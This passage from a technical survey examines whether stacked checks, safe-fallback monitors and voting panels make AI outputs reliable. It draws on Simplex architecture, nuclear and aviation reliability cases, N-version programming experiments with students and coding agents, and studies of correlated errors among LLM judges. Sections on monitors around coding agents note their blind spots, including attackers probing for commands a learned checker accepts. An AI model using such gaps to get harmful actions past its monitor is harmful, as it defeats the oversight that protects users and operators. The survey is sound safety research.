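Another check helps only if it accepts the remaining right answers more often than the remaining wrong ones. The fifth check barely helps, accepting 75.0 percent of the right answers that reach it and 74.2 percent of the wrong ones. The sixth accepts 76.5 percent of the right answers and 77.7 percent of the wrong ones, so it makes the accepted answers slightly less accurate overall. In this example, wrong answers that nearly always pass are more common than right answers that nearly always pass, so a long enough chain leaves mostly wrong answers. The independence formula, by contrast, predicts almost perfect accuracy after twenty checks.

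Aksu's formula conflicts with Han's suggestion that false rejects only add delay if the generator can try again. If new attempts come from the same mix of answers, the system keeps discarding right answers at the same rate. Retrying then replaces the rejected answers but doesn't reduce the share of errors among the accepted ones.

### Simple checkers with a safe fallback

These limits come from checkers whose errors are hard to characterize. Control engineers often instead use checkers small enough to verify. In the Simplex architecture, a complex controller that nobody can fully verify normally runs the system, and a simple, verified one takes over when a monitor detects that the first is about to cause trouble. Lui Sha, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, described the principle in 2001 as "using simplicity to control complexity".

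Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, uses sorting to show how a verified check can make an unreliable program safe to use. A fast sorting program may contain bugs, so the system lets it rearrange the items in a list but not add, change or delete any. A verified routine then checks in one pass whether the result is in order. If it isn't, or if the fast program takes too long, a slow but verified program sorts the list instead. The final list is always correct, however often the fast program fails and whichever lists it fails on, because the verified routine has no blind spots.

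Sorting is unusually convenient because checking the order of a list is much easier than producing it. A monitor in an aircraft often cannot determine whether a steering command is the right one. Simplex therefore uses an easier test, which is whether the simple controller could still recover after the command. If it could, the monitor lets the command through, even if it is a poor one. In Sha's example, the Boeing 777, the normal flight controller is new and complex, and the secondary controller uses control laws from the older 747, which had been in service for more than 25 years. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within the range that the secondary one can handle.

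For the guarantee to hold, Sha requires that faults in the complex part cannot corrupt the simple part, and that the simple part always runs on time. Wan and colleagues prove what the monitor must do for the guarantee to hold for every possible generator, including one that retries or looks for weaknesses. At each step, the whole set of actions the monitor would permit must contain no unsafe ones, except with a small probability that the designers have bounded. It is not enough for each unsafe action to have a small chance of passing. The generator must also have no way around the monitor, and the fallback must be safe. If these conditions hold, a company can replace the generator without redoing the safety argument.

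The monitor also needs enough information to tell safe actions from harmful ones. Suppose the coding agent asks to delete a folder, and the monitor sees only a folder name that could belong to either test files or customer records. If it permits the deletion of test files 90 percent of the time, it must also permit the deletion of customer records 90 percent of the time, because the two requests look identical. Wan and colleagues prove a general version of this trade-off, which no amount of computing can remove. *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (2026) proposes a monitor for agents built on language models, with a guarantee that similarly excludes actions that bypass the monitor's interface and changes in the world that the monitor cannot observe.

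Simplex remains in use for systems with learned parts. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026), a research agenda for machines controlled by software, makes it the basis of protection during operation. *Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents* (2026) calls adapting Simplex to agents that work with text and code an open question. Part of the difficulty is that engineers can calculate an aircraft's stability margin but have no equivalent measure for "a good patch". A small monitor can confirm that a deletion stays inside the test folder, but it can confirm that refunds round correctly only if someone has first written down the rounding rule. The system then depends on that rule being right.

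### Multiplying by the chance that the checker is imperfect

Even a verified monitor may contain a mistake. *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) shows how to account for this without assuming that the two components fail independently.

Their example is the protection system of Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, in which either of two channels can shut the reactor down. The primary channel runs about 100,000 lines of code. Nobody could plausibly claim that so much software was free of faults, so the requirement was at most one failure in 1,000 demands. The secondary channel is hard-wired and so simple that it might have no design faults.

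Let p_A be the probability that the complex channel fails on a given demand, and p_B the probability that the simple channel is imperfect, meaning that there is at least one demand on which it would fail. The system fails only if both channels fail, and the simple channel can fail only if it is imperfect. Littlewood and Rushby then assume the worst, that an imperfect simple channel fails every time the complex one does. The system's failure probability is therefore at most the probability that the complex channel fails and the simple one is imperfect. Imperfection is a fact about the simple channel as a whole, not about today's demand. Once p_A and p_B are known, learning that the simple channel is imperfect says nothing about whether the complex one will fail today. The two probabilities therefore multiply:

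P(system fails) ≤ p_A × p_B

The same step does not work for two channels that are both certain to have faults, because their joint failure rate includes the covariance term from Littlewood and Miller's model, and that term is rarely known.

Littlewood and Rushby extend the result to a monitor that watches a working system and raises an alarm, which is closer to how a monitor around a coding agent works. The table shows the extended result for an agent that issues a harmful command in 1 of every 1,000 tasks.

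| Protection around the agent | Probability that the checker is imperfect | Upper limit on harmful commands that get through |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 1 in 1,000 |
| Small verified monitor | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Small verified monitor, with an allowance of 1 in 100,000 for causes shared with the agent | 1 in 100 | About 2 in 100,000 |
| Learned checker known to make some false accepts | 1 | 1 in 1,000 |

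The monitor improves the limit a hundredfold with only fairly weak evidence that it works, a 99 percent chance that it has no relevant fault. Littlewood and Rushby consider probabilities of imperfection between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000 credible for simple software that engineers have analyzed thoroughly, though they note that people have little experience estimating them. A learned checker with even one known false accept is certainly imperfect, so p_B is 1 and the formula gives no improvement over having no checker.

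The learned checker can still be useful. A company can estimate the rate of harm by multiplying the agent's rate of harmful commands by the share of those commands that the checker accepts. If the agent issues 1 harmful command per 1,000 tasks and the checker accepts 5 percent of them, 5 in 100,000 tasks end in harm, which is not far from the figure for the monitor. But the company has to measure that share on this agent's own harmful commands, whereas the argument for the verified monitor requires no list of the agent's failures. Collecting 300 harmful commands would take about 300,000 tasks, and the result may no longer hold once either model changes or an attacker starts looking for commands that the checker accepts.

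The limit for the monitor also expresses confidence, not a failure rate that the company would observe. A given monitor either has a fault or doesn't. If the company has the 1 in 100 that is faulty, harmful commands could still get through as often as 1 in 1,000 tasks. Littlewood and Rushby cite a rule for such cases from later work by Littlewood and Andrey Povyakalo, which is to multiply the claims and add the doubts. An assessor who is 95 percent sure that the main channel fails less than once in 10,000 demands, and 90 percent sure that the other channel's chance of imperfection is below 1 in 10,000, can be 85 percent sure that the system fails less than once in 100 million demands.

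Shared causes of failure often limit how much a chain of checks can reduce risk. In the third row of the table, half of the remaining risk comes from the allowance for shared causes, and reducing p_B further would help little. In 2005, two engines of an Airbus A340 stopped over Europe because their tanks had run dry, although there was plenty of fuel in other tanks. A fault kept the computer in charge from sending its commands to the pumps. A separate device monitored the fuel level, but the warning system discarded its alarm unless both main fuel computers had failed. This condition made the monitor depend on the computers it was supposed to back up. Littlewood and Rushby think the designers probably added it to avoid false alarms.

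Adding a monitor introduces the risk of false alarms. In 1997 a monitor on American Airlines Flight 903 treated any roll faster than 40 degrees per second as a sign of faulty data. The aircraft was stalling and really was rolling that fast, so the monitor triggered a reset that blanked the pilots' main displays while they were trying to recover. The monitor met its specification, so proving it correct would not have prevented the failure.

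## Experiments with several independently written programs

### The 1986 experiment

Knight and Leveson ran the first experiment designed to test whether separately written programs fail independently, and reported it in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Twenty-seven students at two American universities each wrote a program from the same specification and were told not to discuss it with each other. The program was part of a simplified missile defense system. It read up to 100 radar points, tested them against 15 geometric conditions, such as whether certain points fit inside a circle of a given radius, and decided whether to launch an interceptor.

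Each finished program had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared their results with those of a reference program that had already been through several million tests. Each program produced 241 results per input, and any difference from the reference counted as a failure.

Six of the programs never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1 percent of inputs. If their failures had been independent, two or more programs would have failed together on about 127 inputs, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), a blog post that reanalyzes the data. Two or more actually failed together on 1,255 inputs, and eight failed together on two of those. In a preliminary analysis, every shared fault affected programs from both universities, so having the same teachers does not explain why the students'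 programs failed together.

About half of the 45 faults involved more than one program. Four students compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles, which is equivalent in exact mathematics but not when a computer rounds the numbers. Three points lie on a straight line if the angle between them is 0 or 180 degrees, but other students handled only one of these cases. Because the rest of their code differed, this mistake made one program fail 231 times and another only 37, but the first failed every time the second did.

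### The dispute over what it showed

Algirdas Avižienis, who helped invent N-version programming, and his former students John Kelly, Michael Lyu and Mark Joseph argued that the experiment had measured casual classroom programming rather than their method. They objected that 200 acceptance tests were too few, that the students had followed no required development standard, and that the six-page specification left little room for different solutions. Avižienis conjectured that a rigorous process would have removed most of the faults before acceptance. In a flight-control experiment at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), his group had found only one identical pair among the 82 faults removed from six programs before acceptance.

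Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that a vote fails when programs fail on the same input, whether or not their faults are identical. Some of the faults that caused joint failures in their own experiment were in unrelated parts of the programs. The UCLA group had counted identical faults but had not published how often its programs failed together. The group's specification was 64 pages long partly because it prescribed algorithms and data structures, which left the programmers less room to differ. Knight and Leveson also cited a NASA experiment with 20 programs, developed by a method close to UCLA's. A group that included Kelly analyzed those programs and also rejected the hypothesis that they failed independently.

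The launch problem may still exaggerate how often programs fail together. Bishop (1995), in *Review of Software Design Diversity*, explains that many of its conditions are true if any one group of radar points satisfies them. If a program misjudges one group, another group that satisfies the condition masks the error. Inputs where no other group does so expose the errors of all the programs at once. Bishop estimates that this masking could make joint failures 10 to 100 times as common as independence predicts, even if the underlying errors are unrelated.

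But masking cannot be the whole explanation. The NASA programs processed measurements from motion sensors, which left little scope for masking, and voting among three programs reduced the average failure rate only fourfold. In a later flight-control experiment with much more acceptance testing, the reduction was about thirteenfold after the first round of tests. So Avižienis and his colleagues were probably right that a better process leaves fewer shared faults, but the evidence does not justify assuming it leaves none.

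### Whether voting is still worth the cost

In 1997 the software researcher Les Hatton argued that voting is worthwhile even though independently written programs fail together. He expected three ordinary programs combined by voting to be more reliable than one excellent program built for the same money, and he expected the advantage to grow as programs improve.

Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2000), in *N-version design Versus one Good Version*, tested the second claim on published data. In the 1986 experiment, the average program failed 698 times per million inputs and the average three-program vote failed 37 times, a 19-fold improvement. Without the worst program, which had produced half of all the failures, the improvement was 11-fold. They then removed the next worst programs one at a time to imitate a better development process. The improvement fell to 7-fold before rising as high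 as 92-fold, but so few failures remained by then that the 92-fold figure is not very reliable.

The NASA data showed the opposite trend. Researchers ran those programs under six simulated conditions, some with failed sensors. Voting reduced failures 12-fold and 64-fold in the two conditions where single programs did worst, but only 2- to 5-fold in the four where single programs did better. Littlewood and colleagues concluded that nobody can assume voting is worth its cost without measuring how often the programs fail together. The data also don't show what one team could have achieved with three times the budget. Knight and Leveson knew of only one university experiment that compared voting with alternatives, such as more testing.

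### The same experiment with coding agents

Cost is less of an obstacle when coding agents write the programs. Ron and colleagues repeated the 1986 experiment with the original specification, the same number of acceptance tests and a million new random inputs. They used five agent systems (Cursor, Claude Code, OpenAI Codex, Gemini and OpenCode) running 23 models in total, and asked each combination of agent and model for one program in each of Pascal, Python and Rust. Each of the 69 configurations had one attempt. Twelve produced no usable program, five programs crashed immediately and four gave a wrong answer in the acceptance tests, which left 48 programs.

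Of these 48 programs, 27 never failed. If the failures of the other 21 had been independent, two or more programs would have failed together on about 115 inputs, but this happened on 429. Differences in language and vendor did little to prevent shared failures. Among pairs of failing programs written in different languages, 81 of 146 failed on exactly the same inputs, as did 87 of the 158 pairs from different agent systems and 34 of the 52 pairs from the same system.

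Most of these failures involve two conditions that test whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. A correct program finds the smallest circle that contains all three points. Many programs instead calculated the circumcircle, the circle that passes through all three. The two circles are the same if the points form a triangle with no angle above 90 degrees, but if one angle is larger than that, the circumcircle is too large. For example, the points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1) fit inside a circle of radius 5, but their circumcircle has a radius of 13. If the limit is 6, a program with this fault wrongly reports that the points do not fit.

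A second, smaller group of faults has more to do with the specification, which leaves open whether programs should compare an angle itself or 360 degrees minus that angle. The two comparisons are equivalent in exact arithmetic, but the specification requires a comparison function that ignores tiny differences, and with it they sometimes give different results. Ron and colleagues say in their summary that most errors trace back to weaknesses in the specification. Their analysis of the code supports this for the angles but not for the circles, where the specification was clear and the programs used the wrong formula.

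### How much the vote improved the agents' programs

Voting among three programs cut the average number of failures per million inputs from 387 to 131, and the worst case from 10,469 to 419. No failures occurred in 68 percent of the possible trios, compared with 56 percent of single programs.

One very bad program accounts for much of the improvement in the average. It failed 10,469 times, 56 percent of the failures by all 48 programs. Without it, a single program averages about 173 failures, and a vote of three averages about 123, calculated from the published totals. The table compares this with the 1986 results. The two experiments drew their random inputs differently, so it is better to compare the improvement within each than their failure rates.

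| | Students, 1986 | Coding agents, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Programs tested | 27 | 48 |
| Programs that never failed | 6 | 27 |
| Inputs on which two or more programs failed, if independent | 127 | 115 |
| Inputs on which two or more programs failed, observed | 1,255 | 429 |
| Average failures per million, one program | 698 | 387 |
| Average failures per million, vote of three | 37 | 131 |
| Improvement from voting | 19-fold | 3-fold |
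| Improvement from voting, without the worst program | 11-fold | 1.4-fold |

The agents wrote better programs than the students on average, though professional programmers might have too. Shape of Code notes that later experiments with people had much lower error rates than the 1986 one. The agents gained much less from voting, however, because one fault was far more widespread among their programs than any fault was among the students'. In 1986, according to Bishop, no fault appeared in more than 4 of the 27 programs. The totals that Ron and colleagues published imply that 18 of the 48 agent-written programs failed on the same 419 inputs, and that 16 of those programs failed on no other inputs.

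If a company picks three of the 48 programs at random, the chance that at least two come from this group of 18 is 31 percent. Such a trio gets all 419 inputs wrong, so the shared fault causes an average of about 131 failures per trio (31 percent of 419). That is practically all the failures that remain after voting, which removed nearly all the others. Larger panels would reduce these failures only slowly, because more than a third of the programs have the fault. A random panel of nine would still have a faulty majority 19 percent of the time.

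A longer acceptance test could have produced much of the improvement without voting. The worst program failed on about 1 percent of inputs, so it had a 12 percent chance of passing 200 random tests. With 500 tests, its chance would have been about 0.5 percent. The shared fault is harder to catch this way, because a program that fails 419 times in a million passes 500 random tests 81 percent of the time. Voting, however, protects against a very bad program even if nobody has identified it.

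Treating disagreement as a warning may be more useful than letting the majority decide. In 85 percent of the trios where the shared fault makes the vote go wrong, one program is right but is outvoted two to one. If the company instead investigated whenever the three results differed, the fault would cause an unnoticed error only in trios where all three programs have it, about 5 percent of trios instead of 31 percent. Bishop similarly notes that when several programs are tested against each other, a majority vote can hide a fault shared by two of them that a direct comparison would reveal. However, investigating takes someone's time, and a system that has to act at once may not have that option.

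These results come from one specification and one program per configuration, so another run might produce different faults. None of the 11 admitted programs from OpenAI Codex failed, so on this problem a company that used only Codex would have gained nothing from voting. But the company could not have known that in advance, and the result may not hold for another problem.

### A broader test on 224 problems

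Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, used many more problems. They chose 224 programming-contest problems that were neither too easy nor too hard for language models. Twelve models, none of them among the largest frontier models, wrote five solutions to each problem for every combination of five programming languages and three prompt styles. Nogueira and colleagues discarded the 41 percent of programs that failed any of three basic tests, then ran the rest on about 30 tests per problem.

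The study counted a program or a vote as reliable on a problem only if it passed every test. Average reliability was 0.88 for one program, 0.90 for a vote of three and 0.91 for a vote of five. To judge the size of the 0.03 improvement from one program to a vote of five, the study divided it by the improvement that voting would have brought if the programs had failed independently.

Suppose a problem has 30 tests, program A passes them all, and programs B and C each fail three. Only one of the three programs is fully correct, so their average reliability is 0.33. If B and C failed independently, they would both fail a given test with probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. A majority vote would then pass each test with probability 0.99, and all 30 with probability 0.99³⁰, or about 0.74. The expected improvement under independence is 0.74 − 0.33 = 0.41.

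If B and C fail different tests, the vote passes every test and the actual improvement is 0.67. If they fail even one test together, the vote does not pass every test and the change is −0.33. A single trio's improvement can be far above or below the expected one, so Nogueira and colleagues add up the actual improvements over many trios and divide by the sum of the expected ones. A ratio of 1 means that voting helped as much as it would if failures were independent, and 0 means that it gave no overall improvement.

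| How the programs in a vote were chosen | Share of the expected improvement, three programs | Share of the expected improvement, five programs |
|---|---|---|
| All combinations | 0.43 | 0.44 |
| All from the same model | 0.27 | 0.24 |
| From at least two models | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| All in the same programming language | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| All from the same style of prompt | 0.41 | 0.42 |

The overall figure of 0.44 means that reliability rose from 0.88 to 0.91, whereas independent failures would have raised it to roughly 0.95. The calculation treats every test for a problem as equally hard, so part of the shortfall reflects the differences in difficulty that Eckhardt and Lee modeled, though a company loses the same improvement whatever the cause.

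Using different models helped more than changing the language or the prompt. The two models that complemented each other best, GPT-OSS and Gemini 2.0 Flash, achieved 0.69 of the expected improvement with five programs. But no combination was more reliable than the best single model. GPT-OSS alone scored 0.98, and the most reliable pair, GPT-OSS with GPT-4.1-mini, scored 0.97.

Nogueira and colleagues also read about 650 partly correct programs to see why they failed. On one problem, which depended on how values were arranged in a grid, 34 programs showed 16 different patterns of failed tests. Most of them made the same basic mistake of relying on totals, such as the size of the grid, and ignoring the arrangement. Failing different tests is therefore weak evidence that two programs have different faults. Such programs may outvote each other's errors on the available tests and still fail together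 on an untested input. On another problem, 254 programs used a method that was too slow for large inputs, and 209 of these came from four models.

### Faults in the specification

In these experiments, a program is correct if it meets its specification. Ron and colleagues compared each program with a reference written from the same specification, and Nogueira and colleagues chose contest problems with precise instructions and one correct behavior. So neither experiment could detect a specification that was clear but wrong. In ordinary use, such a specification is one more fault that all the programs share. For example, voting among agents that follow the billing specification would not catch a mistaken rounding rule in it.

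Shape of Code mentions the shared specification as a possible cause of shared mistakes but reports no known published studies of it. Several of the early experiments that Bishop reviews do provide evidence. In one, at the German nuclear research center KFK, only 12 of the 104 faults in three reactor-shutdown programs came from the specification, but 10 of those 12 were among the 18 faults that remained after acceptance testing. Testing had removed most of the programmers' own mistakes but few of those in the specification.

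In another experiment, experienced teams in England, Norway and Finland each wrote a program to protect a nuclear reactor. When the researchers tested the three programs against each other, every fault they found came from an omission or ambiguity in the requirements. Five faults appeared in only one program, because the teams had interpreted the text differently, and two appeared in two programs. An ambiguous specification can therefore make programs disagree. Comparing their outputs will reveal the disagreement, and a vote may resolve it correctly, but neither method helps when a clear but mistaken rule produces no disagreement.

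Better procedures can reduce ambiguity. In the UCLA experiment, teams sent questions to a coordinator, who sent any correction to every team and checked that they had acted on it. Only 2 of 93 faults were shared faults related to the specification, one caused by illegible text and the other by a team that missed a correction. Coding agents can also ask questions, but someone who knows the right answer has to reply.

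Writing several specifications is another option, but they may contradict each other, and they may all contain the same wrong rule. Bishop warns that relying too much on different programs may only produce "high conformity to the wrong specification". He suggests adding a protective system that works on a different principle, so it does not depend on the same requirements. For the billing program, the accountants could work out a sample of refunds by hand from the company's actual policy rather than from the specification they gave the agents.

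## Measurements of shared errors across language models

The experiments with generated programs used tasks with exact specifications. Companies also want to use panels of models for work that no program can test, such as answering questions or grading text. Researchers have compared models on thousands of items of this kind. Many of these studies use judges, which are models that grade or label text, as checker models do.

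### How often two models give the same wrong answer

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong option on multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. It used published answers from two leaderboards, Hugging Face's, with 349 models and 12,032 questions, and Stanford's Helm, with 71 models and 14,042 questions.

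Helm questions have three wrong options, so two models choosing among them at random would match a third of the time. When both models in a pair were wrong, they chose the same answer 60 percent of the time on average. Most Hugging Face questions have ten options, which lowers the chance rate to 12.7 percent, but the pairs matched 42.3 percent of the time.

Wrong answers can outvote a right one only when they match. However, the 60 percent figure does not measure how often two models are wrong on the same question. Random choice is also a weak baseline, because test writers often include a wrong option that follows from a common mistake, and two models can both choose it without having learned from the same text.

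Models matched more often when they came from the same company, shared an architecture or were more accurate. On Helm, two models that were both one standard deviation more accurate than average matched about 13 percentage points more often, while coming from the same company added only 2 points. On Hugging Face, higher accuracy added about 5 points, a shared company 7 and a shared architecture 8. Someone who builds a panel from each provider's best model may therefore get less variety than they expect.

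Mistakes in the answer key probably explain part of the link between accuracy and shared errors. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined 37 models on more than 12,000 questions and found 160 that every model got wrong. On seven of these, at least 36 models chose the same wrong option, and in some such cases the test was flawed. If 1 percent of a test's questions have the wrong answer marked as correct, those questions make up about 2 percent of the apparent errors for a model that scores 50 percent, but about 10 percent for a model that scores 90 percent. Two accurate models will also tend to give the correct answer to these questions, which is then scored as a shared error.

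### Correcting for accuracy

Accurate models agree often simply because both are right. Two independent models with 90 percent accuracy are both right on 81 percent of questions, and two with 50 percent accuracy on only 25 percent. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, therefore measure how far two models agree beyond what their accuracy predicts. Their measure is called CAPA, for chance adjusted probabilistic agreement:

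CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

For models with accuracies a₁ and a₂ on questions with m options, the expected agreement is a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂)/(m − 1). The first term is the chance that both are right, and the second is the chance that both choose the same wrong option. CAPA is 0 if the models agree as often as independent models would, and 1 if they always agree.

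Suppose two models give the same answer to 88 percent of four-option questions. If each is right 90 percent of the time, the expected agreement is 81.3 percent and CAPA is 0.36. If each is right half the time, the expected agreement is 33.3 percent and CAPA is 0.82. The same raw agreement therefore indicates much more similarity when the models are often wrong. The full version of CAPA also uses the probability each model gives to every option, so two models that are nearly undecided between the same two options do not count as completely different.

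With this correction, Goel and colleagues still found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. But the formula for expected agreement assumes that all wrong options are equally likely, so tempting wrong options and faulty answer keys can also raise CAPA.

Goel and colleagues then tested how similarity affects judging. Nine judges graded free-text answers from 39 models to 8,707 questions, without seeing the reference answers. The judge Qwen2.5-72B marked 71 percent of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model in the same family, as correct, and 67 percent of those from Llama-3.1-70B. But on multiple-choice versions of the questions, Llama-3.1-70B was more accurate, scoring 51 percent against 41 percent for Qwen2.5-7B. After controlling for accuracy, the correlation between a judge's score for a model and the model's similarity to the judge ranged from 0.35 to 0.65.

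A judge model is likely to accept another model's mistake if it would make the same mistake itself. Kim and colleagues found that judges overrate weaker models for this reason, and underrate stronger models whose correct answers they do not recognize. Choosing a checker from another provider therefore does not make its errors independent of the generator's.

### Nine judges and their best member

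Kohli's panel of nine judges from seven model families gained little from voting. In the MNLI and SNLI tests, a judge decides whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. In AlphaNLI it picks the likelier of two explanations, and in RewardBench the better of two replies. Each test had 1,000 items.

| Test | Effective number of votes | Accuracy of the panel | Accuracy of the best single judge |
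|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% |
| SNLI | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% |
| AlphaNLI | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% |
| RewardBench | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% |

The panel matched its best member on MNLI and beat the average judge, which scored 67.5 percent. On the other three tests, it scored lower than its best member. Using different providers made errors only slightly less alike, with a correlation of 0.39 between judges from different families and about 0.44 between judges from the same family. The highest correlation, 0.60, was between Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors more alike and the panel slightly less accurate. Kohli also tried giving more weight to the more accurate judges, which gained at most 0.2 points over a simple majority.

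All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 MNLI items. If their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one.

On the first three tests, the correct label is the one that most of 100 human annotators chose. Kohli estimated that ten human votes, drawn at random from those same 100 labels, are worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes, about twice as many as the nine models' votes are worth. If most annotators misread a sentence, their misreading becomes the correct label, so the data can't reveal errors shared by most people but can reveal those shared by most models. The comparison therefore shows that the models depart from the human consensus together, but it is weak evidence that people's errors are more independent than the models'.

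Ambiguous items explain much of the 5.1 percent. Of the 51 items that every judge got wrong, 36 were in the third of the test on which people disagreed most, and only 5 were in the third on which they agreed most, about 1.5 percent of that third. On 22 of the 51, no label had the support of half the annotators, so it means little to call the models wrong. The other 29 are better evidence of shared errors.

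However, ambiguity in the test items does not explain why the panel's nine votes were equivalent to so few independent votes. On the 179 MNLI items where at least 80 percent of annotators agreed, they were still equivalent to only 2.67. The figure was even lower on RewardBench, which does not poll annotators to decide the correct answers.

### How often every model fails

Chen counted co-failures directly, using up to 67 models from 21 providers.

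| Test | Models | Questions | Questions every model got wrong | Co-failure rate (95 percent interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (MATH-500) | 67 | 330 | 17 | 5.2% (3.0–8.1%) |
| Harder mathematics (MATH-Hard) | 67 | 298 | 13 | 4.4% (2.3–7.3%) |
| Competitive programming | 18 | 63 | 5 | 7.9% (2.6–17.6%) |
| Graduate-level science, free response | 18 | 79 | 10 | 12.7% (6.2–22.0%) |
| Graduate-level science, multiple choice | 52 | 130 | 0 | 0% (0–3%) |

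On MATH-500, a statistical model fitted to how often each pair of models failed together predicted a co-failure rate of 2.3 percent, but the observed rate was 5.2 percent. Chen took the excess as a sign that every model fails on some problems for a common reason. But if the companion page's audit is right that all 17 co-failures were evaluation errors, the true rate is probably below 1 percent. The prediction would also need recalculating, because it used the same grades. Chen graded MATH-Hard automatically too, so its 13 co-failures may include similar errors.

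The programming result is more trustworthy because Chen kept only problems whose published solution passed the grader's tests. But five co-failures are too few to give a precise rate, and the grader was unofficial.

The rate at which all models failed the same science question depended heavily on the test format and the grading rule. Chen first gave the models four options for each question, and at least one model chose the correct option every time. Chen then removed the options, had 18 models write their own answers, and used five judges to compare these with the reference answer. All 18 models failed on 10 of 79 questions, or 12.7 percent. This rate falls to 3.8 percent if one judge's approval is enough, and rises to 24.1 percent if all five judges must approve.

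Part of the difference between the formats comes from lucky guesses. If 18 models guess independently and at random among four options, there is a 99.4 percent chance that at least one will be right. A multiple-choice test can therefore have no co-failures even if it includes questions that no model can solve. Since a coding agent has to write its answer, the free-response rate is the better guide to how often a panel of coding agents would all fail.

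These rates describe models that answer fairly directly, because Chen excluded versions designed to reason at length first. The best model solved only 83.6 percent of the MATH-500 problems, and stronger systems would probably fail together on them less often.

### Agreement as a sign of correctness

A company that has no correct answers to check against may trust whatever its models agree on. Agreement is some evidence that an answer is right. In Kohli's MNLI test, unanimous verdicts were wrong 9.1 percent of the time, compared with 36.9 percent for split verdicts. But if the judges had erred independently, only about 0.02 percent of unanimous verdicts would have been wrong.

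A single model's agreement with itself is also weak evidence that its answer is right. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analyzed 265,000 answers that 53 participants in a graduate course had collected from three OpenAI models, with 50 answers for each question in each run. The more often a model repeated its most common answer, the more likely that answer was to be right, but the relationship was weak, with rank correlations between 0.20 and 0.59. On graduate-level science questions, the largest model, GPT-4.1, gave the same answer at least 80 percent of the time in 77 percent of cases, and 48 percent of those answers were wrong. The smaller GPT-4.1 mini was about as accurate overall but repeated itself less, and its highly consistent answers were wrong 36 percent of the time.

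Newer models show the same pattern. In *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026) asked GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 finance questions in several versions, for example with the options reordered or the question reworded. About 90 percent of all answers were highly consistent across versions. By the study's counts, 5.8 percent of the consistent answers were wrong, compared with 34 percent of the inconsistent ones. Because most answers were consistent, they still made up 60 percent of the wrong answers. Keeping only consistent answers cut the error rate by about a third.

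The remaining errors were hard to remove by asking again. In 78 percent of the consistently wrong cases, the model gave the same wrong answer to every version. Asking the other model helped less than it would have if the two had erred independently, because both were wrong on 282 of 4,264 items, compared with about 45 expected with independent errors.

When models agree with each other but contradict a reference label, the label may also be wrong. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) collected 83 cases in which one judging model confidently contradicted the reference label. The median verdict of three language models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek matched that judge's answer in 82 of them. Either shared errors or mistaken labels could explain this result.

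### When a panel beats its best member

*SynthAVE* (Scarinci, Negri and colleagues, 2026), a study by Amazon researchers, found a clear gain from voting. Judges decided whether a product description supports a stated attribute, such as a laptop stand being silver. The researchers combined seven models from different families with three prompts each and ran all 21 judge configurations on 12,726 artificial product listings in four languages. The configurations' errors had an average pairwise correlation of 0.36, so the 21 votes were equivalent to about 2.6 independent ones, hardly more than the equivalent for Kohli's nine. The panel still scored 95.0 percent, compared with 92.1 percent for the best single configuration.

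The reference labels are biased toward the panel, however. Each listing came with a label from the process that generated it. Scarinci and colleagues accepted this label as correct without review for the 88.9 percent of listings where the panel's majority agreed with it. An expert decided the remaining 1,416 and sided with the panel in 786 (56 percent).

To see how many wrong labels this let through, an expert reviewed 400 of the accepted cases and overturned 12. None of the 100 unanimous verdicts in the sample needed changing, so unanimity was a much better sign of correctness here than in Kohli's test. Adjusting for the overturned cases lowers the panel's score to about 93 percent. The score of the panel's best single configuration would also change, but nobody has published by how much. To match the panel, that configuration would have to be right in about seven out of ten cases where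 the panel and the accepted label were both wrong. That seems unlikely, so the panel probably beat it, though by less than the published 3 points.

This panel beat its best member and Kohli's did not, but their effective numbers of votes are too close to explain the difference. Comparing each panel's vote and best member with its average member is more useful. On MNLI, the vote scored 4.5 points above the average judge and the best judge scored 4.3 points above it, so they tied. On the product listings, the vote scored 7 points above average by the published labels, while the best configuration was only about 4 points above. Voting is therefore worthwhile when the members correct many of one another's errors and none of them is far better than the rest.

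Weak members can make an ensemble less accurate than its best model. Chen tested all 455 trios from a pool of 15 models. On the harder of two question sets, the majority vote was on average 10 points less accurate than the trio's best member. Two weaker models often outvoted a stronger one. Chen then formed panels of three models with similar accuracy and compared them with three samples from the best of those models. The mixed panels were about 2.7 points more accurate on average. Their errors had a correlation of 0.42, compared with 0.80 for repeated samples of one model. On mathematics, the advantage was 2 points, too small to distinguish from chance.

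Adding models also works better than adding prompts. Scarinci and colleagues found that three judges averaged 91.8 percent when built from three models with one prompt each, and 89.9 percent when built from one model with three prompts. The gains from extra models shrank quickly. Nine configurations from three models averaged 93.7 percent, about 1.5 points below the result with all 21.

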